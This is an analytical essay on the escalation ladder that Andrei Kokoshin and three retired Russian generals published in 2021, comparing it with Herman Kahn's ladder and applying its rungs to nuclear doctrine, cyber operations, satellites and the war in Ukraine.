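# Andrei Kokoshin and his co-authors on the escalation and de-escalation of crises and wars

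## The authors, their writings and the idea of an escalation ladder

Andrei Kokoshin is a Russian scholar of war and a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. He has written for more than two decades on how a crisis between nuclear powers might turn into a war, and how such a war might turn nuclear. In 2021 he and three retired generals, Yuri Baluevsky, Viktor Esin and Alexander Shlyakhturov, published *Issues of Escalation and De-escalation of Crisis Situations, Armed Conflicts and Wars*. The 88-page book centres on an escalation ladder, a numbered list of 17 steps in rough order of severity, from a worsening political quarrel to the mass use of nuclear weapons against cities. The authors took the idea from the American strategist Herman Kahn, who drew up a ladder with 44 rungs in 1965.

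### Four careers

Kokoshin trained as an engineer at the Bauman technical institute in Moscow. In the 1980s, as deputy director of the Soviet academy's institute for the study of the United States and Canada, he supervised a laboratory that built computer models of strategic stability, in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first. He was first deputy defence minister from April 1992 to August 1997, then ran the Defence Council and, from March to September 1998, the Security Council. Kokoshin (2024), in *Strategic Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Deterrence in Russia's National Security Policy*, recalls helping to prepare the Security Council's July 1998 decisions on nuclear policy. They provided for work on the missile-attack warning system and kept both the shorter-range nuclear weapons and all three parts of the strategic force (land-based missiles, submarines and bombers), weapons whose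 uses he later ranked on an escalation ladder.

Baluevsky had been chief of the General Staff, the top military post in Russia, and then deputy secretary of the Security Council. Clint Reach, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, reviewed the 2021 book for the NATO Defense College in *Escalation and Deescalation of Crises, Armed Conflicts, and Wars* (2022), which is the main source on Esin and Shlyakhturov. According to Reach, Esin was deputy commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles, and Shlyakhturov led military intelligence, the GRU, from 2009 to 2011.

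Reach guesses from these careers how the co-authors divided the work. He presumes that Shlyakhturov approved the lower rungs, on information campaigns and hybrid methods, and thinks it likely that Baluevsky and Esin shaped the rungs on local, regional and nuclear war. But Kokoshin could have supplied much of this material himself. He had already published *The "Hybrid War" Phenomenon in the Coercive Component of Current World Politics* (2018), and his own earlier ladder went up to a strategic nuclear exchange.

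The men also knew one another's work well before 2021. Baluevsky and Esin both sat on the editorial board of Kokoshin's *Political-Military and Military-Strategic Problems of Russia's National Security and International Security* (2013), and Baluevsky signed the foreword with two other generals. By 2021 none of the four held a command, although Baluevsky was still one of the defence ministry's general inspectors. Their book is therefore an argument by well-connected former officials and is not official doctrine. Reach nevertheless places its picture of modern war "squarely within the Russian mainstream".

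### Kahn's ladder and what it is for

When Kahn published *On Escalation* in 1965, many people feared that the first nuclear shot would set off all the rest. He wanted to show that the opening stages of a nuclear war might proceed in steps, with a decision at each one. His ladder starts with an "ostensible crisis", in which, as The Harvard Crimson (1965) explained in a review, neither side takes the other's demands seriously. Nuclear weapons are first used at rung 15, and the historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counted "almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons" after that. By rung 21 the world has reached what Kahn called "bizarre crises", in which, according to The New York Review of Books, governments use atomic weapons sparingly and gradually raise the pace unless one of them gives way. At rung 44, "spasm war", a nation fires its whole arsenal to do the greatest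 possible damage.

Kahn sorted the 44 rungs into seven groups with six thresholds between them. He also compared the ladder to a lift that stops at the seven floors of a department store, each floor holding options of varying intensity. In the same passage, which Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces, he called the ladder a "scenario generator". An analyst places a quarrel on a rung and asks what each government could do next: climb, step down, or stay. Repeating the question produces a path from the quarrel to an aftermath, and different answers produce different paths.

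A list of rungs doesn't explain why a state would move from one to another, so the analyst also needs an account of motive. An essay on Kahn's theory in Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) gives two conditions under which further escalation is especially likely: a threat to a state's existence, and losing at the present level of fighting. Escalating looks less dangerous than backing down in the first case, and less dangerous than staying at the same level in the second.

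Kahn warned his readers against treating the ladder as a rigid template for every crisis. The rungs are ordered by severity, but events can skip rungs or move back down. Kokoshin and his co-authors say explicitly that a nuclear conflict "can arise abruptly" (in Reach's translation), without passing through local and regional war. They also allow that hybrid war might belong lower on the list than where they put it.

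Even as a loose tool the ladder has critics, including Kahn himself, whose book, reissued by Routledge as Kahn (2010), has a chapter on the metaphor's defects. Some actions don't clearly move up or down the ladder. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* gives the example of the American response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Washington increased military aid, which looks like a step up, but promised not to send troops, which looks like a step down. Arms Control Wonk (2009) also objects that Cold War writing on escalation relied heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

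Kokoshin shares the second worry, although he adopted Kahn's ladder. Kokoshin (2020), in *On Some Methodological Issues of the Study of Wars*, argues that irrational factors could turn a confrontation into a nuclear war without any considered decision to start one. He cites a 2015 book he wrote with Baluevsky and another general, V. Ya. Potapov. On this view, a nuclear war could still be a continuation of policy, as the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz said of war in general, but the policy would be irrational. If that is right, the ladder is more useful for recognising where a crisis stands than for predicting what a government will do next.

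### Terms

Escalation means a rise in the violence of a conflict or a widening of its scope. Two governments that have been exchanging threats escalate when they start flying strike aircraft along each other's borders. In horizontal escalation, the conflict spreads to new places, countries or fields of action without necessarily becoming more violent. For example, a state under pressure on a land border escalates horizontally if it responds by harassing its rival's shipping in a distant sea.

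A threshold is a boundary whose crossing both sides would recognise as a change in the kind of conflict. The standard example is the first use of a nuclear weapon. An author can add rungs to a list at will, but a threshold works only if both governments see it. In his 2013 book, Kokoshin described a similar idea in terms from physics. He wrote that stability depends on a "potential barrier", and that an outside disturbance that carries two powers over it takes them from peacetime dealings into a different, military logic that leads towards nuclear war.

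Escalation dominance is the ability to raise a conflict to a level at which the opponent cannot respond effectively. Suppose one side can destroy ports and power stations a thousand kilometres away with conventional missiles, while the other has only artillery and nuclear weapons. The second side must then accept the damage or use nuclear weapons, which it dreads doing. Kokoshin wrote in 2024 that one of the tasks of deterrence is to prevent an adversary from gaining such a position. Baluevsky and his fellow signatories wrote in 2013 that almost nobody else in Russia was working on the subject.

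The remaining terms concern weapons. Non-strategic nuclear weapons have shorter ranges and are meant for use within a theatre of war, for instance a nuclear warhead on a short-range missile aimed at a military airfield. A dual-use launcher, such as Russia's Iskander missile system, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional weapon. An adversary that sees one move cannot tell from the launcher alone which kind of war is coming. General-purpose forces, according to the Russian definitions that Reach cites, are the armed forces apart from strategic nuclear forces and formations with dual-use launchers. They therefore include a tank regiment but exclude an Iskander brigade, even when it carries only conventional warheads.

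Russian authors other than these four also see a role for non-strategic nuclear weapons. For *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management*, Fink and Kofman (2020) collected more than 700 Russian articles on deterrence and nuclear questions and found about 150 that were directly about managing escalation. In this literature, non-strategic nuclear weapons remained prominent in plans for regional conflicts, while strategic nuclear forces mattered at the highest thresholds. The prevailing opinion was that nuclear threats would not be credible early in a conflict. Fink and Kofman concentrated on authors from defence ministry institutes and military academies, so their findings are a fairly independent check on the work of a group whose leading figure is a civilian academic.

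### From the 2003 book to the 2024 article

Kokoshin's first book on this subject was *Nuclear Conflicts in the 21st Century* (2003), which covers the types, forms and possible participants of such conflicts. He dates his phrase "pre-nuclear deterrence" to this book, meaning the threat of precise long-range conventional strikes before any nuclear use. He was thus interested from the start in what happens below the nuclear threshold, and this interest shaped both of his ladders.

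The 2013 book's chapter on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 describes how escalation can lead to further escalation. Moscow and Washington both raised the readiness of their forces. This made military sense and put political pressure on the opponent, but it also made an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Kokoshin observed that the safeguards against such a launch generally work better when tension is low than in a crisis, when they are most needed.

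Kokoshin then presented the first ladder in *Issues in the Applied Theory of War* (2018). In the introduction he says that a conflict, however sharp, is a war only if the parties use the specific means of armed struggle, and he wants "trade wars", "information wars" and "cyberwars" put in quotation marks. By that standard, several of the lowest rungs he later drew with his co-authors, such as sanctions and threatening statements, still belong to peacetime. In the first chapter he dwells on Friedrich Engels's 1888 forecast that the first shot in Europe would make the drivers drop the reins and the horses bolt. The forecast fits poorly with the idea of a ladder, on which somebody can stop and decide at every rung, but Kokoshin seems to have had both in mind.

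The ladder appears near the end of the book, in a chapter on the direction of war. In *War Through an Interdisciplinary Lens*, Vladimir Zolotarev (2018) notes that Kokoshin proposed it as "one of the working variants". Zolotarev, a retired major general, was one of the book's pre-publication referees, so his praise for it carries little weight, but his account is good evidence of how tentative the proposal was.

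According to Reach, the 2018 ladder has ten rungs, beginning with crisis and ending with a strategic nuclear exchange. The top four are known in more detail from Mehdiyeva (2022), in *The Problems of the Applied Theory of War*, another review for the NATO Defense College:

- At rung 7, "nuclear conflict" begins. One or more nuclear powers use their arsenals as an instrument of verbal pressure, and nobody fires a nuclear weapon.
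- Rung 8 is a demonstrative nuclear explosion in a deserted area, away from people and military targets.
- At rung 9, non-strategic nuclear weapons strike military facilities.
- Rung 10 is the strategic nuclear strike.

Mehdiyeva illustrates rung 7 with events from April 2022, when Russia tested its Sarmat intercontinental missile during the war in Ukraine and President Putin said it would give "food for thought" to those who threatened the country. The example is her own, since the book came out four years before the test.

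None of the three reviewers lists rungs 2 to 6. Zolotarev reports that Kokoshin thought the most useful meaning of hybrid war was armed violence kept below the threshold of a limited, local conventional war. That threshold must fall within those rungs. Hybrid war and local war probably had their own rungs, as they do in the 2021 book, but the reviewers do not confirm this.

A count of the rungs shows how far the Russian ladders moved from their model.

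| Ladder | Rungs in all | Rung of first nuclear use | Rungs from there to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn, 1965 | 44 | 15 | 30 |
| Kokoshin, 2018 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Kokoshin and co-authors, 2021 | 17 | 14 | 4 |

Kahn placed about two thirds of his rungs at or above the first nuclear use. In the 2021 ladder the share is less than a quarter. That ladder has seven more rungs than its predecessor, and five of them lie below the stage of open nuclear pressure. The difference from Kahn may be partly because he had no cyber operations or long-range precision missiles to grade. The authors' opinions probably matter too. Reach reports that they seriously doubt whether a nuclear war could stay limited, which would give them little reason to divide one into thirty stages.

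The 2021 book is just over 12,000 words long, and Reach thinks its main purpose is to add detail to the 2018 ladder. In the 2024 article, Kokoshin cited the book to argue that diplomats and soldiers must manage escalation together to keep a conflict from becoming uncontrollable, and that Russia should include the subject in its defence plan. His proposal does not show how much of the ladder has entered Russian planning. Kokoshin also takes Russia's side in the conflict he analyses, and in the same article he accuses the "collective West" of waging a proxy war against Russia through Ukraine.

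The 2024 article is freely available in Russian. The publisher's public extract from the 2018 book ends in the second chapter, about 190 pages before the ladder, so the book's ten rungs are known only from reviewers' descriptions. Anyone without the printed 2021 book has to rely on Reach's review, which translates the definitions of all 17 rungs. Those translations are good evidence of what the four authors wrote, but his remarks on who contributed which rung, or what sort of war they had in mind, are an informed outsider's interpretation.

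## The seventeen rungs and the thresholds between them

The table condenses the definitions of the 17 rungs that Reach translated.

| Rung | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Relations worsen: information campaigns, attempts to unsettle the other side's politics, sanctions |
| 2 | Threats to use force, including on behalf of allies |
| 3 | Political crisis with exercises, bomber flights and naval visits, but no combat |
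| 4 | Hybrid war: small-scale combat by special forces, mercenaries or proxies, alongside political, economic and information pressure |
| 5 | A deliberate or accidental clash between great powers, with deaths and serious damage to equipment |
| 6 | Local conventional war for limited aims, fought with part of the general-purpose forces |
| 7 | Regional war on land, at sea and in the air, without attacks on satellites |
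| 8 | Limited conventional war with attacks on satellites, except those that warn of missile launches |
| 9 | Large-scale conventional war without the destruction of big cities, chemical works or nuclear power plants |
| 10 | Large-scale conventional war with cyberattacks on government and vital civilian infrastructure |
| 11 | Conventional war with the disruption of big cities and the destruction of chemical works and nuclear power plants |
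| 12 | Nuclear conflict: at least one state uses its nuclear weapons as a direct means of pressure |
| 13 | Loss of a great power's nuclear-missile submarine to conventional weapons, deliberate or not |
| 14 | Demonstrative nuclear explosion in an empty area |
| 15 | Limited nuclear strikes on military facilities and forces |
| 16 | Strategic nuclear strikes on military targets, with an attempt to spare civilians and the economy |
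| 17 | Mass use of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, including against big cities |

Reach gives the rungs as one continuous list, without the named thresholds Kahn used. But the definitions change in kind at three points: force is first used at rung 4, armies fight openly at rung 6, and a government brings its nuclear weapons into the bargaining at rung 12. The first nuclear explosion comes at rung 14.

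### Pressure, hybrid war and incidents

The first three rungs involve no shooting. Governments impose sanctions, issue threats and, at rung 3, make shows of force by moving forces to where the opponent can see them. Kokoshin and his co-authors place these shows of force in the "grey zone" between peace and war, and add that activity in that zone already implies horizontal escalation.

Rung 4 adds small-scale combat, which makes it the first rung of war proper by Kokoshin's standard. Sokov (2025), an analyst outside Russia, draws the line in the same place in *Russian Hybrid (New Generation) Warfare*. He treats a limited use of force as a defining part of hybrid war, and would classify an information campaign without any use of force as propaganda.

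Kokoshin and his co-authors allow that hybrid war could sit even below the political crisis of rung 3. They have a point, because a state can send mercenaries somewhere and deny it while its diplomats carry on as usual. Sokov finds only four Russian cases that meet his definition of hybrid war. One of them, the operations in the Sahel that began modestly around 2018, did not grow out of a military stand-off between great powers. But if hybrid war moves below rung 3, the first shots come before the first open show of force, and the ladder no longer has a single boundary between pressure and combat. Hybrid war is a poor threshold in any case, because a state that fights through proxies is often trying to hide that it has crossed one.

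Rung 5 is the first on which the forces of great powers kill each other, perhaps by accident. It need not follow hybrid war, since two aircraft can collide during the border flights of rung 3. The authors probably placed it according to how dangerous they think it is, more than when they expect it to happen.

### Conventional war

The step to rung 6 is from an incident, which a pilot can cause, to a local war, which has political aims and requires a government to commit part of its army. Kokoshin and his co-authors follow the official Russian scale here. *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine* (Minic, 2025) summarises the definitions in the military doctrines of 2000, 2010 and 2014. In these doctrines, states fight a local war within their own borders for limited objectives. A regional war has significant objectives and involves states or groups of states from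 one region. A large-scale war has radical objectives and involves many states from different regions, including the major powers.

Rungs 6, 7 and 9 match these three sizes of war. The others come from a second scale, based on which targets the two sides still spare. This is why a "limited" war at rung 8 stands above a regional war at rung 7. Kokoshin and his co-authors evidently regard attacks on satellites as a bigger step than widening the battlefield. By rung 10, cyber operations have spread from armies to government and civilian life.

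At rung 11 the attackers use conventional weapons, but the authors say the result can be equated with the use of weapons of mass destruction, because a strike on a large chemical works or a nuclear power plant could contaminate a wide area and kill many people. Russia's military doctrine, as Arbatov (2022) quotes it in *The Ukrainian Crisis and Strategic Stability*, reserves the right to answer weapons of mass destruction with nuclear weapons. A government that accepted the authors' equation could claim that right after a conventional missile hit a reactor, an awkward consequence that Reach doesn't discuss.

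Reach finds that attacks on such targets have been commonplace in Russian military writing for at least 30 years. Russian planners with few precision missiles valued these attacks because the loss of such targets would set off further failures. Minic cites theorists who proposed in 2000 that regional nuclear deterrence should target Western Europe's nuclear power plants from the start of a conflict. On the 2021 ladder, the plants become targets much later, at the last stage before open nuclear pressure.

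### Why a regional war might not stay regional

The authors make their main claim about escalation in the definition of rung 7. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A regional war between great powers would do damage far beyond the battlefield. It would break supply chains and trade routes, shake financial markets and cause an enormous global economic crisis.
2. Both governments would find it extremely difficult to keep the fighting within limits.
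3. Neither side would want to admit defeat.
4. Each would therefore keep raising the level of the fighting, up to the nuclear threshold.

Kokoshin and his co-authors attribute the warning about this danger to "many experts", and the warning extends only to the threshold of nuclear use. In Reach's reading, such a war would probably approach nuclear use, "if not cross" into it.

The first step is weaker than it seems, because a ruinous war also gives both governments a reason to stop. The economic damage leads them to escalate only if it makes a compromise harder to defend at home. The second step is better supported. According to Mehdiyeva, Kokoshin's 2018 book adopts Clausewitz's idea of friction, the many small causes that make easy things difficult in war. Danger, stress and exhaustion interact, mistakes compound, and commanders can lose control of their forces.

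The argument depends mostly on its third step, which assumes a war where no truce is available that both sides could present as something other than defeat. Governments that don't want to admit defeat have often accepted such truces. In 2018 Kokoshin described how a war might reach that point. The opponent raises the stakes, and a leader would then lose face by retreating or risk catastrophe by escalating further.

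Reach gives a more specific motive. Russian officers worry that NATO's conventional strikes could overwhelm them, and they have watched American-led air campaigns in Yugoslavia, Iraq and Libya end with the regime's fall. A Russian leadership losing on its periphery might therefore see defeat as the end of the state. If so, the third step is much more plausible for the side with the weaker conventional forces, and the argument becomes mainly a prediction about Russia.

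Past crises are only a partial test of the ladder. In *Avoiding Nuclear War*, Baranovsky and colleagues (2022) compare the escalation "ladder" in several crises that ended without nuclear use. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the United States feared that the Soviet Union was about to intervene and put its forces on higher alert. Soviet leaders raised the readiness of only some missile units. US leaders took this as a sign that the Soviets did not intend to match the American stakes, and the alert ended within two days. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes how President Biden tried to help Ukraine defend itself while avoiding a war between NATO and Russian forces, two aims that were often in tension.

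In both cases, leaders chose not to escalate, but they did so before their own armies were fighting each other. Neither case is therefore evidence of whether two great powers could stop once they had reached rung 7, and Kokoshin and his co-authors might still be right about that.

### Nuclear pressure and the first explosion

The violence can fall between rungs 11 and 12, because contamination from a wrecked reactor may have killed thousands at rung 11, while nobody needs to die at rung 12. The authors seem to switch here from measuring the harm done to measuring how close a nuclear exchange is. This is a reasonable place for a boundary, because an adversary facing open nuclear pressure has to consider in every later decision whether the next step will bring the first nuclear explosion.

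Kokoshin and his co-authors warn that a conflict can also start at rung 12, and something like this happened a year after the book came out. Arbatov recounts that on 24 February 2022, as the invasion of Ukraine began, President Putin warned outsiders that interfering would bring consequences they had never faced in their history. Three days later he put Russia's deterrence forces on a special regime of combat duty, citing sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO officials. Russia and NATO had not fought each other at any level. Arbatov adds that Putin went beyond the published doctrine by threatening states that might obstruct a Russian operation abroad.

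Sokov calls Russia's threats since 2022 a "nuclear hybrid operation" because Moscow combined them with political messages and psychological pressure on Western governments and publics. On this account, Russia was using the instrument of rung 12 for a purpose that belongs to rung 4, so a government could be on both rungs at once.

Kokoshin and his co-authors also treat nuclear pressure as a single rung in their 2021 ladder, which is rather coarse. According to Minic, Russian theorists of the 1990s and early 2000s had divided the approach to nuclear use into several stages. The first was to raise the readiness of non-strategic nuclear forces, followed by issuing warheads to the troops and later deploying the units that carry them. An opponent could hope to observe these steps one by one.

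Kokoshin and his co-authors place a demonstration shot after the loss of a missile submarine at rung 13 and before strikes on military targets. This is clearly an order of increasing harm, since an explosion in a desert kills nobody. A demonstration also leaves the opponent time to reconsider. Reach does not report their reasons in detail, but the earlier Russian literature gives some that fit a demonstration. According to Minic's summary, its theorists wanted the first use to be more "sensational" than destructive, to raise the adversary's fear of war. They also recommended ultimatums, damage in graduated doses, and a way for the enemy to lose while saving face.

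In the same literature, Minic finds a practical objection to waiting so long. Russian theorists feared that modern precision weapons would destroy tactical nuclear weapons on the battlefield, so they leaned towards using nuclear weapons at the outset. By rung 14 the two sides may have been bombing each other's launchers for weeks, and a commander with few left might prefer to skip the demonstration. Still, the ladder's order matches Russian exercises held between 2004 and 2010, in which nuclear use came in the last phase of a conventional war, when the enemy was clearly winning.

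### Whether a nuclear war could stay limited

In a passage that Reach quotes, the authors doubt that a nuclear war could stay limited, because the first nuclear use would change both the military situation and the political and psychological atmosphere in which leaders make decisions. Together, they write, these changes would lead "inevitably" to a massive exchange of nuclear strikes. They again attribute this view to many experts, Russian and foreign.

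The passage does not explain how either effect would work. The first may follow from Kokoshin's view, expressed in other writings, that irrational decisions become more likely and safeguards less reliable as tension rises. The second would probably occur because each side would fear losing its remaining weapons and want to fire them first. Both effects are plausible, but "inevitably" is too strong. No two nuclear powers have exchanged nuclear strikes, so nobody has enough evidence to be certain either way.

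The authors' doubt is in tension with rungs 14 to 16, which all describe nuclear use short of the worst. The two are compatible if these rungs describe what a government might try, and rung 16 is defined only as an attempt to spare civilians. Kokoshin's advice to Russia is harder to reconcile with the doubt. His 2024 article returned to a 2009 proposal that Russia present the threat of precision conventional strikes as a last warning before the selective use of relatively low-yield nuclear warheads. Such a threat may deter because nobody could be sure of controlling what followed, but Kokoshin is then recommending that Russia threaten to start the massive exchange he expects.

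Other Russian writers had argued outright for limited nuclear use. The 1993 military doctrine still included a warning that any use of nuclear weapons, however limited, could grow into a massive exchange. According to Minic, theorists complained that this warning made adversaries doubt Russia's leaders would ever act. The 1997 National Security Concept dropped it, and opponents of limited nuclear war soon lost influence. The new strategy depended on the belief that Western societies were more sensitive to damage than Russia and would therefore back down. Some Russian theorists thought this belief was dangerous and wrong.

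The argument has revived since the invasion of Ukraine. *From Restraining to Deterring* (Trenin, Avakyants and Karaganov, 2024) is the published version of a report meant to help update Russia's deterrence policy. Sergei Karaganov publicly called for a lower threshold for nuclear use in 2023. Although he and Kokoshin belong to different camps, he was one of the pre-publication referees of Kokoshin's 2018 book.

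The American case for limited options starts from the view, stated in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, that Russia "mistakenly assesses" that nuclear escalation would end a conflict on favourable terms (quoted in Sinovets 2018, *Escalation for De-Escalation?*). The United States responded with a less powerful warhead, the W76-2, for the Trident missiles on its submarines. Konstantin Bogdanov, a Moscow arms-control researcher writing for the Russian International Affairs Council, describes it as a version of the standard W76-1 without the original second stage, the part that produces most of a thermonuclear weapon's energy. The submarine USS Tennessee took the new warhead on patrol in the Atlantic in late 2019, and the Pentagon announced the deployment on 4 February 2020.

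In early 2020, US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, held an exercise simulating a conflict in Europe in which the two sides exchanged low-yield nuclear strikes. The 2021 authors suggest that the Americans were working out procedures for using the W76-2. The timing makes this a reasonable guess, although Reach cites no direct evidence for it.

They also see a dilemma for Washington. In the late Cold War, NATO commanders expected to ask for nuclear weapons because the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces. Now Russia is the weaker side and has the incentive to escalate, and American officials disagree about how to respond. The authors cite two positions from *The Bomb*, a 2020 history by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Antony Blinken, later secretary of state, reportedly balked at answering a Russian nuclear strike in kind. The former defence secretary Ashton Carter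 held that refusing to do so would destroy the guarantees America's allies rely on.

Carter's is the best argument for limited options because it requires only that the alternative be worse, not that anybody be confident about controlling a nuclear war. Reach reports no direct reply to it from the authors. They would presumably answer that a reply in kind starts the exchange that destroys the allies along with everyone else. Taylor, in *Deterring Russian Nuclear Threats with Low-Yield Nukes May Encourage Limited Nuclear War*, objects instead that the new American weapons may reinforce Russian fears of Western aggression. A Trident with one small warhead also looks much like any other Trident in flight, so Moscow might not recognise a limited strike until it was over.

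### Radars and bombers in the war in Ukraine

Two Ukrainian attacks allow a rough test of the upper rungs. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a radar station near Armavir, in southern Russia, that detects incoming ballistic missiles. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched drones from lorries inside Russia and destroyed or damaged strategic bombers at several air bases. Kokoshin and his co-authors wrote before either attack, so placing the attacks on the ladder is an inference from their definitions.

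No rung mentions an attack on a ground radar. The nearest provisions are the ban on cyber operations against early-warning systems at rung 6 and the exemption for warning satellites at rung 8, which suggest that the authors wanted the whole warning system left alone. In the measure Kokoshin adopts in his 2024 article, the value of early warning is the number of warheads Russia could launch while an attack was still in the air, minus the number it could launch after absorbing one. Disabling a radar would reduce that difference. Russia's 2020 nuclear policy also listed, among the grounds for using nuclear weapons, attacks on critical sites that would disrupt a nuclear response. Arbatov thought this clause was probably about cyberattacks and similar interference with the command system, but it could cover an attack on a radar.

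Ukraine's attack on the bombers most closely matches rung 13, since bombers and missile submarines are both parts of Russia's strategic force. The war otherwise looked like rung 6 or 7, and Russia did not go on to rung 14. In October 2025, Minic called the prospect of a limited, demonstrative nuclear strike in this war very slim. Russia's strongest nuclear signals had come earlier, in November 2024, when it published a doctrine with a lower threshold for nuclear use and fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine.

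One explanation is that the attacker's identity matters as much as the target. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed the raid with a disarming strike on Russia, whereas the same raid by American aircraft might have looked like the start of one. The authors allow for this only in places, such as at rung 13, where they mention an "unidentified third party". The bombers may also matter less than the submarines. When Kokoshin argued in 2024 that a disarming strike on Russia would be senseless, he pointed to mobile launchers, hardened silos and quiet submarines.

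### How others have received the ladder

Reach considers the book's picture of modern war mainstream in Russia. He writes that Russian military experts take it for granted that a regional war would bring the destruction of satellites and vital civilian infrastructure. They disagree mostly about which weapons to use. His judgement fits the conventional rungs well, but it fits the doubts of Kokoshin and his co-authors about limited nuclear war less well, since by Minic's account the military theorists who shared those doubts had lost the argument by the end of the 1990s.

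Russian military writers on hybrid war have taken more interest in the lower half of the ladder. At least one theorist has cited the four authors for treating hybrid war as a turning point, at which a worsening political crisis passes into a limited use of force. Reach notes that Russian writers have long used the term for what the United States and its allies do to unfriendly countries. A Russian officer who reads the ladder may therefore think of rung 4 as something the West has already done to Russia.

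## Cyber operations, satellites and artificial intelligence in the model

Most rungs of the 2021 ladder describe events that an outsider could see. A cyber operation may cause no visible damage, and its victim may take weeks to notice it, so Kokoshin and his co-authors rank cyber operations by target, moving from armies in the field to governments and civilian life. A year earlier, Karasev (2020) wrote in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* that many experts saw a need to work out how new information technology fits into nuclear arms control, which was already in crisis.

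### Cyber operations ranked by target

Russian specialists distinguish cyberwar, in which program code damages or takes over machines, from information war, which tries to change what people believe. The 2021 authors keep the two apart. Information operations appear at rung 1, while "combat cyber operations" appear only at rung 6, with the first open war between armies. In Reach's translation, the definitions set these limits on cyber operations and on attacks in space:

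| Rung | Cyber operations | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Only against the general-purpose forces in the war, with no effect on government, strategic nuclear forces, early-warning systems or civilian infrastructure | No mention |
| 7 | On a larger scale than at rung 6 | Both sides spare them |
| 8 | No mention | Attacks begin, but nobody destroys the satellites that warn of missile launches |
| 9 | Only against military targets, in the theatre of war and beyond it | No mention |
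| 10 | Against government and important civilian infrastructure | No mention |

The order is sensible up to a point, because jamming an artillery unit's radios affects a battle, whereas shutting down a power grid affects a state's ability to look after its people. Reach thinks that Russian planners value cyber weapons, like scarce precision missiles, for their knock-on effects. Those effects complicate a ranking by target, because the attacker doesn't fully control what fails after the target is hit. An operation against a military railway depot at rung 6 might also stop civilian trains. It is unclear whether that would break the limit, because one clause of the definition rules out only "large-scale" cyber operations against civilian targets and the next rules out any effect on civilian infrastructure.

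Rung 9 has a bigger gap. The definition of rung 6 protects strategic nuclear forces and warning systems by name, but rung 9 requires only that the targets be military, as missile bases and warning radars are. The wording therefore allows these to be attacked three rungs before open nuclear pressure, though the authors probably did not intend that.

The ladder does not explicitly mention cyber operations before rung 6, though they presumably belong among the "other means" of rung 4. Mehdiyeva reports that in 2018 Kokoshin doubted whether hybrid war was new but conceded that cyber operations were a significant addition to it. A peacetime cyberattack on a power grid is harder to place, because its target puts it at rung 10 while Kokoshin's rule that a conflict without armed force is not a war puts it below rung 4. A government using the ladder to judge how seriously to take such an attack would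 get two very different answers.

A government would also have to enforce these limits on its own forces. According to Mehdiyeva, Kokoshin worried that political leaders who confine a war within a rigid framework could stifle their officers' initiative, and Russian observers think fear of superiors makes this worse in Russia. The problem would probably be acute for cyber units, because if they needed permission to enter each new network, the way in might close before permission came.

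### A disabled launcher

Kokoshin and his co-authors single out the effect of cyber operations on non-strategic nuclear weapons as a danger in a local war. They write that many experts believe an operation against these weapons cannot be distinguished from one against conventional weapons on similar launchers. Reach remarks that the authors do not explain how the danger would arise. A hypothetical example can show how it might.

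Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting over a border province. A missile brigade on one side has been hitting the other's airfields with conventional warheads. The brigade's launchers can also fire nuclear warheads, which are in a depot some distance away.

1. The other side wants to protect its airfields. It breaks into the network that sends targets to the brigade, and one launcher goes dead.
2. The owner knows which warhead was on the launcher, but not what the attacker wanted. An attempt to stop the conventional missiles and the start of an attempt to destroy the owner's nuclear force would look the same.
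3. The owner's engineers cannot say quickly whether the same code is in other launchers, or even whether this was an attack or a fault.
4. Fearing that it will lose the rest, the owner moves nuclear warheads from the depot to the launchers that still work.
5. The attacker sees the warheads move and concludes that its opponent is preparing to use nuclear weapons in a local war.

A conventional missile strike on the launcher would create the same doubt about the attacker's purpose. The cyber operation is worse mainly because of the third step. After an air raid the owner can count the destroyed launchers, but after a cyber operation even launchers that appear to work might contain malicious code.

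The chain could break at the fourth step. A state with missile submarines and intercontinental missiles can still retaliate after losing some short-range launchers, so it has no pressing need to move warheads. Russia might be more worried than this suggests. Reach describes preserving enough dual-use systems to escalate to nuclear use as a persistent Russian concern, because NATO could threaten those systems with conventional weapons. The four authors think NATO could also threaten them with cyber weapons.

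The definition of general-purpose forces also creates a problem. Rung 6 confines cyber operations to these forces, which in Russian usage exclude dual-use formations. On a strict reading, the attacker broke the limit at the first step, but it might well think it had hit an ordinary missile unit in an ordinary war.

### Satellites and the warning system

Kokoshin and his co-authors put the first attacks on satellites at rung 8, above a regional war. His other writings suggest why he would regard this as a large step. In 2024 he wrote that military activity in space and cyberspace had added new dimensions to strategic stability. He also wrote that precise conventional strikes depend even more than nuclear deterrence on reconnaissance, targeting and navigation, including Russia's GLONASS satellites. If Russia lost many of its satellites at rung 8, it would find it harder to carry out the conventional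 strikes that he wants to use as a last warning before nuclear weapons, and would have fewer options below the nuclear threshold.

Attacks on satellites can affect nuclear forces more directly. Kokoshin describes how Russia could use information about foreign reconnaissance satellites to hide its mobile missile units or move them out of danger. According to Mehdiyeva, he thought in 2018 that using lasers and other new weapons against enemy satellites could help Russia's strategic forces inflict unacceptable damage in a retaliatory strike. An American government that lost reconnaissance satellites at rung 8 might therefore wonder whether Russia was trying to win a conventional war or protecting its missiles before a nuclear one.

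The satellites that warn of missile launches are still exempt at rung 8. A government that lost them in a war would have to choose between waiting without information and launching on suspicion, so both sides have an interest in sparing them. However, the exemption only rules out "destroying" the warning satellites, while rung 8 includes the "functional defeat" of satellites, which leaves them in orbit but useless. Blinding a warning satellite with a laser might therefore be allowed, unless the difference is an accident of wording. Reach's translation of the later rungs doesn't specify when attacks on the warning system begin, and neither does anything he reports from the rest of the book. A side planning the strikes of rung 16 would have a strong motive to blind its opponent first, so these attacks would have to begin somewhere on the ladder.

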